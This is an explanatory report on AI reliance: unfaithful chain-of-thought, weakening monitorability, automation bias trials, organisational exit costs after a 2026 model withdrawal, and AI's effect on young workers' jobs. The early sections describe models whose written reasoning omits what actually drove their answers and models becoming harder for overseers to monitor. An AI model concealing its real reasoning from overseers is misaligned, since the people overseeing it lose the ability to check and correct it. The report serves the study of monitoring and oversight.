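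Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often help, but they can leave out what decided the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model picks C with the hint and something else without it, the hint changed its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of such cases. In the rest, a user who read the model's argument for C would not have learned that the hint was the real cause.

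Providers also make their models harder to check. Some show users only a summary of a model's written reasoning, and *Assessing the Current Limitations of Large Language Models* notes that the data used to train such models remain undisclosed. A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to GPT-4 in March and June 2023, and its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. A firm that had tested the March version could have kept relying on test results that no longer held.

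Outsiders often can't settle even basic questions about a current model. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, describes a press report that OpenAI had used a new technique in GPT-6 Astra which may have made its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes the report but accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. It says this was unintentional, and customers have no way to find out who is right.

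### Better models write down less

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) recommended monitoring AI systems' visible reasoning for misbehaviour, but warned that this approach might be fragile. The warning has held up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, tracks the properties that allow overseers to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One reason is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

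OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity can do more without writing anything down, much as someone good at arithmetic multiplies 17 by 6 in her head while a beginner needs paper. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and urges every leading AI company to publish its own figures.

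This research is among the most direct evidence that any part of the three harms grows with capability, because it compares weaker and stronger models, which the trials with doctors and pupils did not. Neither falling prices nor a manager's orders can explain how many steps a model needs to write down. Pretraining is one of the main sources of capability, so a developer cannot easily keep the capability it brings and avoid the side effect.

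However, the evidence concerns only one condition for checking. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies because a model that can solve a problem without written steps may still write them. Most users never read the reasoning, so losing it first affects developers and auditors. They can also look at what an agent does, but the volume of activity, which depends on how much people delegate, is making that harder. Mills cites a researcher's view that agents now do so much that people can't realistically monitor them without using more AI.

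*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), by contrast, reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely. Both results could be true if stronger models write fewer steps but follow those they write. Developers may also be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to put as much information as possible about its output into its visible reasoning. After this training, monitors that read the reasoning were better at predicting safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. It is unclear whether such training can keep up with improvements in pretraining.

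### Reading the model's internal state

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from the numbers inside it, so it could work even when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared several ways of detecting whether hints like those described above had driven a model's answer. Some of the models wrote their reasoning out, while others did part of it internally. The most consistent method was a probe, a small program that looks for a particular pattern in the model's internal activity as it produces the answer. The probe did well however the model represented its reasoning.

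That is encouraging, because it suggests the information remains inside the model after it disappears from the text. But the researchers knew what to look for, and could tell when the model had relied on the hint by comparing its answers with and without it. An employer who wonders whether applicants' postcodes influence a hiring model could in principle commission a similar probe, but one who doesn't know what to suspect would need a more general method. Either way, someone needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service normally lack.

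Giving people more explanation of an AI's output does not ensure that they judge it better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) suggest that detailed explanations overload busy people, who then accept the output by default.

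### Two rates that an accuracy score hides

Over-reliance is the share of an AI system's wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that they reject. The over-reliance rate is the share of errors not caught that was used in the earlier calculation of uncaught errors.

Suppose a model drafts 100 replies to customers and 10 are wrong. An editor who approves everything makes the right decision 90 times, although her over-reliance is 100%. A second editor stops 8 of the 10 wrong replies but also rejects 18 of the 90 good ones, so his over-reliance and under-reliance are both 20%. He makes the right decision only 80 times, so an accuracy score would rank him below the first editor, even though her review changes nothing. His employer might still prefer him if a wrong reply does much more harm than a needless rewrite.

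Calculating both rates also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 school pupils looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the labels in a public database, their accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it. A panel of radiologists then graded the same images and judged 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The panel members often disagreed with one another at first, so their labels are not certain either.

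### What happens when the suggestion is wrong

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,784 participants recruited online. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether an emissions figure presented as extracted by AI from each table was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could control the errors.

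Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules for counting emissions to spot. On one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and just 21% of participants accepted it.

Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong suggestions, apparently to save themselves work, but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The requirement therefore did not reduce overall accuracy, although Beck and colleagues stress the rise in over-reliance. Neither group did very well, since rejecting every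 suggestion would have given an accuracy of 57% (four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong).

Participants who liked AI accepted more of the wrong suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that people quickly come to trust a system that starts well. The study covered only ten tables in one sitting, so it didn't test the effect of months of correct results.

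Professionals make the same mistake. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. These gaps combine the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, measured the harm separately and found that wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

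Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had been taught about AI and could choose whether to consult its recommendations. Those who received some deliberately flawed recommendations scored about 14 percentage points lower than those who received only sound ones.

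### Professionals doing their own jobs

The results look better in some studies with realistic tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all had experts doing work that matched their jobs, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the task. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully. That can't fully explain the bias, since the radiologists above were experts reading mammograms.

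*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They usually spotted these, and their assessments contained fewer errors with the model than without it. The 6.5% may leave out fabrications they missed, since it comes from their own reports.

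In another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers would also have seen this result if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if its mistakes were too rare to change the notes much.

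Doctors may also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors probably rejected the model's correct answers, though others may have asked it poor questions and never seen its best answers.

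Office workers' own accounts fit the experiments, but self-reports are weaker evidence. A team from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025 about how they used generative AI. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Less effort may have been appropriate if the AI was good at those tasks.

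### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In all these experiments with planted errors, the AI was wrong far more often than a good current model would be on most office tasks. After the first ten suggestions, 30% of those the radiologists saw were wrong, as were 57% of those Beck and colleagues' participants saw in the scored part. A more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), used ChatGPT-5.1 but planted errors in three of six cases. Researchers plant this many errors because they need enough to count, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well people would check a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

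People probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The clearest evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for a tool among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a contract summary is a different task, but people probably miss more there too when errors are rare, just as the accountants checked less once mistakes became rare.

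Checking also becomes less worthwhile as models make fewer errors. If each check takes five minutes and a model is wrong once in 20 cases, a checker who catches every error finds one every 100 minutes. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the checker finds one every 83 hours. An employer might reasonably stop paying for the checks, unless an error could be very expensive.

The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. A better model eliminates errors like swapped digits first and leaves the conceptual ones, which Beck and colleagues' participants usually missed even though they knew to look for mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A trial comparing weak and strong models, like the one described earlier, could test whether over-reliance grows with capability.

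### When it is right to defer

Accepting an output without checking it is not always a mistake. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) takes up the possibility that doctors who overrule better systems will make care worse. A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 1% of cases, a doctor does so in 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 10,000 cases, they would do as follows:

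| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | 9,405 | 495 |
| Model wrong | 95 | 5 |

The doctor and the model disagree in 590 of the 10,000 cases, and the model is right in 84% of those. A doctor who always trusts her own judgement makes 500 errors, while one who always defers to the model makes 100. If she could settle every disagreement correctly, for example with a further test, the only errors left would be the five cases where both were wrong. To get this benefit, she has to form an opinion before she sees the model's in all 10,000 cases. She also has to investigate when they disagree, even though she is usually the one who is wrong.

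In practice, the doctor's mistakes and the model's are often related. If the same kind of scan misleads both, they will agree on more wrong answers than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that the doctor has no information the model lacks. A doctor whose patient has just mentioned a symptom that is missing from the record may have good reason to overrule a system that does better than her on average.

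Deferring is therefore reasonable when a system has a better record than its user on cases like the present one and the user has no extra information. The record needs to be recent, because the provider may have changed the model. Whether deferring is reasonable also varies from person to person. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The less experienced doctors, who had the most to gain from deferring, were also the least able to tell when they shouldn't.

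### Emotional dependence

People can also rely on a chatbot for comfort or company, and find it hard to stop. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users it had then. The estimate doesn't measure whether the attachment was harmful. It also relies on OpenAI's own classification of conversations, which outsiders can't repeat, and the company warned that small changes in method can shift figures for something so rare.

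Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have tens of millions of users. Bengio and colleagues write that a small share of these users show increased loneliness and less contact with other people. Experiments have given mixed results. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 adults and found that those who used a chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The features the researchers assigned at random, such as whether the chatbot spoke or wrote, had less consistent effects.

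This kind of dependence probably does not grow with capability in the sense used here. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a companion. Within days, the company brought the older model back for paying customers.

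## Finding out whether an organisation could work without its AI

An organisation depends on an AI system if its work would suffer without it, so the most direct test is to switch the system off and see what happens. The exit cost is all the time, money and output the organisation would lose by giving the system up.

Usage figures are a poor substitute for this test. An office that uses a model for every email may lose only a few minutes a day without it, while an office that uses one four times a year may need it for a tax calculation that nobody there can do any more.

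Whether an organisation could cope also depends on what it loses and for how long. A firm that could switch to another provider within a day may still be unable to do the work by hand, and one that can easily postpone its work for an afternoon may go out of business if the system stays off for a month.

### Working out the exit cost

An assessor can begin by listing the tasks that the organisation delegates to AI and finding out whose model does each one. Many products run on another company's model, so this means asking suppliers. After the US government forced two models off the market in June 2026, the research firm Forrester published *Total Recall*, which recommends asking suppliers how they choose their models, how they will announce changes and whether they have tested a fallback. The assessor then estimates how long each task could wait, who could still do it by hand and how much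 it would cost to switch to a replacement.

Suppose a letting agency delegates three tasks. The figures are invented.

| Task | Model behind it | Longest tolerable delay | Hours a week by hand | Staff hours available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting repair requests | Model A, through a chatbot supplier | 4 hours | 40 | 40 |
| Screening applicants | Model A, through a screening company | 3 days | 30 | 10 |
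| Drafting tenancy agreements | Model B, bought directly | 1 week | 15 | 20 |

The agency's repairs and screening products both run on Model A, although the agency may believe it has spread its risk because they come from different suppliers. Everyone in the office can sort repair requests, but only one employee still knows how to screen applicants. Staff have 40 spare hours for repairs, including her 10. If Model A disappears, the two tasks will need 70 hours of work and have to share those 40.

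Temporary staff could cover the missing 10 hours of repair sorting for £300 a week. They can't screen applicants, so 40 of the 60 applications that arrive each week would go unprocessed. If moving both tasks to Model B takes three weeks, the backlog reaches 120 applications and the temporary staff cost £900. If a contractor also charges £3,000 to set up and test the replacements, and ten landlords move to a rival, each taking £400 in fees, the exit cost is £7,900.

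Returning to manual work permanently would cost far more. At £30 an hour, 70 hours a week comes to about £109,000 a year, minus whatever the agency saves on the two products. The agency would also have to train more people to screen applicants. It depends heavily on AI, but only mildly on Model A's provider.

The last column of the table should come from a trial, because an employee who screened applicants five years ago may wrongly believe she still can. The agency could switch the systems off for one day a month and record the backlog and the errors. These days would also give staff some practice, like the period of manual control Bainbridge wanted in every shift.

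### Accountants who did not know what their software did

A one-day trial would have missed the worst problem in the best-documented case of an organisation withdrawing automation. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) is a study of a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, its accountants had used a program that calculated depreciation, the gradual loss in value of things a company owns, and filled in the tax forms. The calculation is tricky in Finland because companies may record different depreciation in their accounts and tax returns, and must track the difference. In 2015 the company replaced the program with a general accounting system that left most of this work to people.

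The old program was conventional software, not AI, but it was reliable enough that the accountants trusted it without understanding everything it did. They rarely read the explanations it gave of its logic. Training sessions on new tax rules seemed irrelevant to them because the software would apply the rules anyway.

This made it hard to plan the switch. The accountants could say what they wanted from the new system, but they couldn't list everything the old one did automatically. The new package left out the function that allocated the difference between the two kinds of depreciation to the company's assets. One accountant remembered people calling it a "luxury feature". Nobody made these allocations for two years, and the accountants discovered the omission only because the numbers in the balance sheet didn't match. The episode caused major issues for clients, according to iTnews' *AI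 and skillsets*.

An assessor should list the delegated tasks using both what the system produces and what staff remember. The trial also has to cover work that is done only once a year.

The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, taking courses and writing manuals together. They paid the old program's maker for advice on the hardest cases. They could still open the old program to look at past data, so they copied its tax form into a spreadsheet and checked their new calculations against its old ones. A customer of a commercial AI service usually can't keep a copy of the model, but can keep a record of its inputs and outputs.

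Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on the memories of the only three people at the company who had used both systems, instead of testing their skills. One of the three had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. Some of the disruption came from the extra work, which would have affected even a fully skilled team. But the missing allocations are hard to explain by workload alone, because the staff did not know that anyone had to make them.

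*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organisations often expect human abilities to return once a system is gone, but that those abilities may not return. The paper is conceptual and cites the Finnish study in support. It also gives a reason why such evidence is scarce. Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool after finding that it penalised women. Journalists covered the bias in detail, but no independent account describes how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards.

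### The withdrawal of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 came back the next day.

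Customers could easily switch to Anthropic's other models, which kept working. Fable 5 was also only three days old. It had already drawn 22 requests for every 100 sent to the older Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers a service that routes companies' requests to many AI providers. But most businesses had not yet built anything important on it, and Forrester thought the withdrawal was unlikely to have seriously affected them.

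The traffic data suggest that most customers stayed with Anthropic. At Vercel, Anthropic's share of spending was 65% in May and 61% in June, about the same as in April. On OpenRouter, a similar service, Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 5% between the week of the withdrawal and the last full week of June, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026). It was still well above its level in the week before Fable 5 came out.

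*Quantitative Analysis* puts more weight on market share. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic dropped from 20.7% to 17.6% over those two weeks, while the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. However, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the withdrawal, and developers may have moved to it because it was cheap and capable rather than because of the withdrawal. The zero is also misleading, because the blog's daily figures show that an older GLM model already carried between 1% and 2% of the traffic, which the weekly shares seem to leave out.

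A withdrawn system may also come back changed. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 to satisfy the government. The filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and those requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. After the first week, subscribers on several plans had to pay for Fable 5 with usage credits. A company that had just waited for the model's return would have had to retest its work and recalculate its costs.

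The US Department of War's move away from Anthropic gives a rough idea of how long a deliberate exit takes. About three months after falling out with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, the department announced that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models (Fortune, 2026). So even a very well-funded organisation, acting on orders from the top, may still have had up to a third of its workflows left to move. The figure comes from one side of a public dispute, and it does not show how well the replacements work.

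Most European executives had not considered such a withdrawal. In *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to get* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the United States could cut off access. The risk of losing access may not change what companies buy. In a survey that Birchall cites, 43% of organisations said that cost and performance outweighed concerns about relying on foreign technology.

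None of this measures what happened to people's work, but economists have measured that for an earlier ban. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked it there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the daily output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. A similar ban today could have a very different effect, because ChatGPT was then only four months old and much weaker than current models, and some Italians bypassed the block.

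### What outages reveal

Outages are more common than bans but usually end within a day. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers had problems for more than ten hours. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, games, messaging apps and the AI search engine Perplexity for about 15 hours. Amazon said an automated system had left a directory entry for one of its databases empty and failed to repair it, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

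On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, caused serious disruption for about three hours and took almost six to clear completely. During that time many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, so an office that planned to use one as a backup for the other would have lost both.

Public accounts of these outages give their duration and the services affected, but hardly ever describe how customers' staff coped. An organisation can find that out for itself with little effort by noting which tasks stopped, who took them over, how many mistakes they made and how long it took to clear the backlog. An outage of a few hours can't show what a month without the AI would do, but it comes without warning, as the June order did, so people can't prepare for it as they might for a planned trial.

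### Failing together

Suppose 100 firms each use a different system, and each system fails on 1% of days for unrelated reasons. On average, one firm is without its system each day, and more than five lose theirs on the same day only about once in five years. Now suppose all 100 use the same model, which also fails on 1% of days. Each firm still loses three or four days a year, but all 100 now lose the same days, which is called correlated failure. A temporary staffing agency that can help five firms at once could deal with almost every failure when the systems are separate, but it could help only five of the 100 firms when a shared model fails.

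Errors can be correlated too. If a screening model wrongly rejects people with an unusual work history, every letting agency that uses it will turn away the same applicants. Human readers also make mistakes, but another may accept an applicant whom the first rejected.

Using two providers helps only if they fail for different reasons. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that while Anthropic's models were off, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A European company that kept an OpenAI model as its fallback therefore depended on the US government for access to both. Forrester warns against simply switching to a European or Chinese model, because those are subject to their own governments and export rules. It suggests keeping such models as a backup and testing them before they are needed.

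Waymo's driverless taxis are an example outside the office. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars run on shared software, so a fault in a few may be present in all, whereas a human taxi driver ignoring a road closure is no reason to stop every other driver.

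But Waymo also reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a November report in Fortune. A shared fault would have to cause 82 more crashes for every 18 the cars had to cancel that advantage. The figure is the company's own, and a good past average can't rule out a rare fault that affects the whole fleet at once. Still, a city that banned these cars to avoid correlated failure would probably have more injuries.

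The pause also caused passengers little trouble. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, and people in a hurry could find a human driver. If driverless taxis had put most human drivers out of business, the same fault would have stranded far more people.

### A few providers, and many cheap alternatives

In June 2026, 95% of what Vercel's customers spent on models went to the four leading US AI companies, and 61% went to Anthropic alone. Few companies host these models, and Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 (McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). A business that buys Claude through Amazon depends on both Amazon and Anthropic, and an outage at either could stop its work.

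The market looks much less concentrated when measured by the amount of text processed. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for 29% of the text in June, up from 11% in April, but less than 4% of spending. Their share of spending is smaller because they cost about a tenth of the average price. These figures cover one service whose main attraction is that customers can change models easily, so they probably overstate how readily other companies would switch.

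Open-weight models make dependence easier to escape because no provider or government can switch off a copy that a company already runs on its own computers. But most companies don't run their own. Vercel's 29% figure covers traffic to four Chinese companies that host the models they make, and those companies can cut customers off or raise prices like any other provider. Customers can then take the same model to a different host.

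Cheap models have also made the least progress where a switch would matter most. Anthropic took at least 72% of spending on coding agents and on back-office agents, where mistakes are costly. Vercel's customers seem to send bulk work to cheap models and pay more for work that has to be right. They could probably replace the cheap models within days, but would find the expensive ones harder to replace.

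Falling prices also help. A given level of ability gets much cheaper every year, so a company that needs only what last year's best model could do will soon have several cheap alternatives, but a company that relies on abilities only the newest model has may have no alternative until competitors catch up.

### Whether better systems deepen dependence

As models improve, it probably becomes easier to switch AI providers but harder to replace AI with people. More models become good enough for any given task, and a capable coding agent can help rewrite the software that connects a company to its provider. But companies also hand more tasks to better models, and fewer employees then keep the practice they would need to take those tasks back.

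The June withdrawal could not show whether an organisation can work without its AI, because customers went back to a model they had used a few days earlier. If Fable 5 had been in place for two years, some customers would have redesigned their work around things that Opus 4.8 could not do.

Dependence can also deepen while a system's capability stays the same. The Finnish accountants' program only calculated depreciation, yet ten years of reliable results were enough for them to lose track of what it did. An organisation can also become more dependent on its system as others adopt similar ones. A letting agency that stops screening applicants by hand can still hire someone from a competitor to do it in an emergency, but once every agency has stopped, there may be nobody left who knows how.

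A company with many branches could separate these effects with the kind of randomised trial described earlier. Some branches would use an older model and others a newer one for a year, and the company would then switch both off for a week. If the branches with the newer model fell further behind, the better model would have made them more dependent.

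## Measuring job losses in the occupations most exposed to AI

Knowing that a model can do a task isn't enough to predict how it will affect jobs. If every letting agency hands applicant screening to a model, the people who used to do it may lose their jobs, move to other work in the same office, or keep their jobs while their agency stops recruiting beginners.

### When automating a task costs jobs

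A job usually combines many tasks. A model that reads tenants' applications substitutes for a letting agent on one of her tasks. If she spent nearly all day reading applications, the agency no longer needs her. But if she also shows flats and negotiates with landlords, the model may complement her by freeing her for work that earns the agency more.

The number of jobs also depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose a model writes first drafts for translation agencies, so they need 25% less labour per page, and competition forces them to cut their prices by 25% too. Customers then order more pages, and the increase depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales change by a factor of 0.75⁻ᵉ and labour per page by a factor of 0.75, so employment changes by a factor of 0.75 × 0.75⁻ᵉ = 0.75¹⁻ᵉ.

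| Price elasticity (*e*) | Pages sold | Employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no change | −25% |
| 0.5 | +15% | −13% |
| 1 | +33% | no change |
| 2 | +78% | +33% |

The same model can therefore reduce employment in one market and increase it in another. The formula is somewhat optimistic, because prices rarely fall as far as labour per unit does. If wages make up half of the agencies' costs, the price falls by only 12.5%, and employment drops by about 2% even at an elasticity of 2. On the other hand, it leaves out new tasks, such as checking machine translations for errors that could lead to a lawsuit.

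AI's effect on wages and employment also depends on whether it takes over the hard tasks or the easy ones. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) cites work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on this point. If a model takes over the routine pages, for example, translators are left with the difficult ones. Fewer people can do that job, so wages may rise while employment falls. If the model instead handles the legal and technical terms and leaves people the light checking, more people can do the job, so wages may fall while employment rises. An assessor who tracks only wages or only employment could therefore misjudge AI's effect on an occupation.

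### How researchers score exposure

Researchers estimate each occupation's exposure to AI because payroll records don't show which tasks a model has taken over. Most start with O\*NET, a US government database that lists about 20 to 30 tasks for each occupation. For a widely used set of scores from 2024, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how susceptible each task was to language models. Researchers average the ratings for each occupation's tasks, rank the occupations and usually divide them into five groups. Software developers and receptionists score high, while cleaners and manual labourers score low.

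Anthropic's Economic Index measures how people use AI rather than what it could do, by estimating what share of conversations with Claude concern each occupation's tasks. It also separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they work on it with the model, which gives a rough measure of how often AI substitutes for workers and how often it complements them. But the index covers only one company's models, and a conversation about bookkeeping may come from a shop owner who never employed a bookkeeper.

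Most exposure scores describe AI at a single moment. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet how much of each task AI could do at five stages of progress, from the systems that preceded ChatGPT to autonomous agents. For customer service representatives, the estimated share rose from about 50% with early language models to more than 80% with models that reason step by step.

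A translator and a programmer could have the same exposure score and face very different demand for their work, so a high score is not a forecast of job losses.

### A 19% gap among young workers

The best-known attempt to link AI exposure to employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use records from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ over 26 million US workers. Their main sample covers firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

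Researchers found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with about 6% in the whole sample.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the most exposed occupations at the start, there were about 89 at the end, which is about 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their employment had grown as fast as in the other occupations.

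The most exposed occupations lost 11% of their jobs. The 19% gap is easy to misread as the share of jobs lost, but nearly half of it comes from growth in less exposed occupations. Some of that growth may be people who would otherwise have gone into exposed ones. If five out of 100 would-be programmers become electricians instead, the number of programmers drops to 95 and the number of electricians rises from 100 to 105. The gap is then almost 10%, although only five people chose a different occupation.

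Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. For example, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. This is evidence against a slump across these occupations, which should have hurt their older staff too.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. After 2022, young workers' likelihood of leaving their firms fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, but hiring rates diverged between the two groups. Dismissals may still play some part, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a Californian study of unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

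### Where AI substitutes for people

The losses were concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks to Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% more for each standard deviation higher an occupation ranked on this kind of use. The difference was about 4% for workers aged 26 to 30 and less than 1% for those over 50. Occupations where people mostly collaborate with Claude had no such losses among young workers and slightly faster employment growth among workers in their forties.

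Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence about the mechanism. There is no obvious reason why a general slowdown would spare the occupations where AI is a complement. When they used more recent data on how people use Claude, the losses from substitution remained, at about 8%, but the pattern for complementary use was less clear.

They suggest that young workers suffer most because AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job. They had GPT-5.4-mini score 7,514 job descriptions for both kinds of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on book learning, while older workers did better in those that rely on experience. However, the pattern for young people is no longer statistically significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation.

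Pay has hardly changed, with base salaries following similar paths in more and less exposed occupations. However, the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Salaries may take years to respond to a drop in demand, or the opposing effects that Autor and Thompson describe may cancel out.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a series

In the original version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 13% decline, using data up to July 2025. They reported 16% in November 2025, and the latest figure is 19%. The reported decline has therefore grown by three percentage points with each release.

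But the first two figures come from a different method, which compares employees in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm. If a firm runs into trouble and cuts all its staff equally, the cuts do not count as an effect of AI. The 19% gap comes from a simple comparison without this adjustment. On that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

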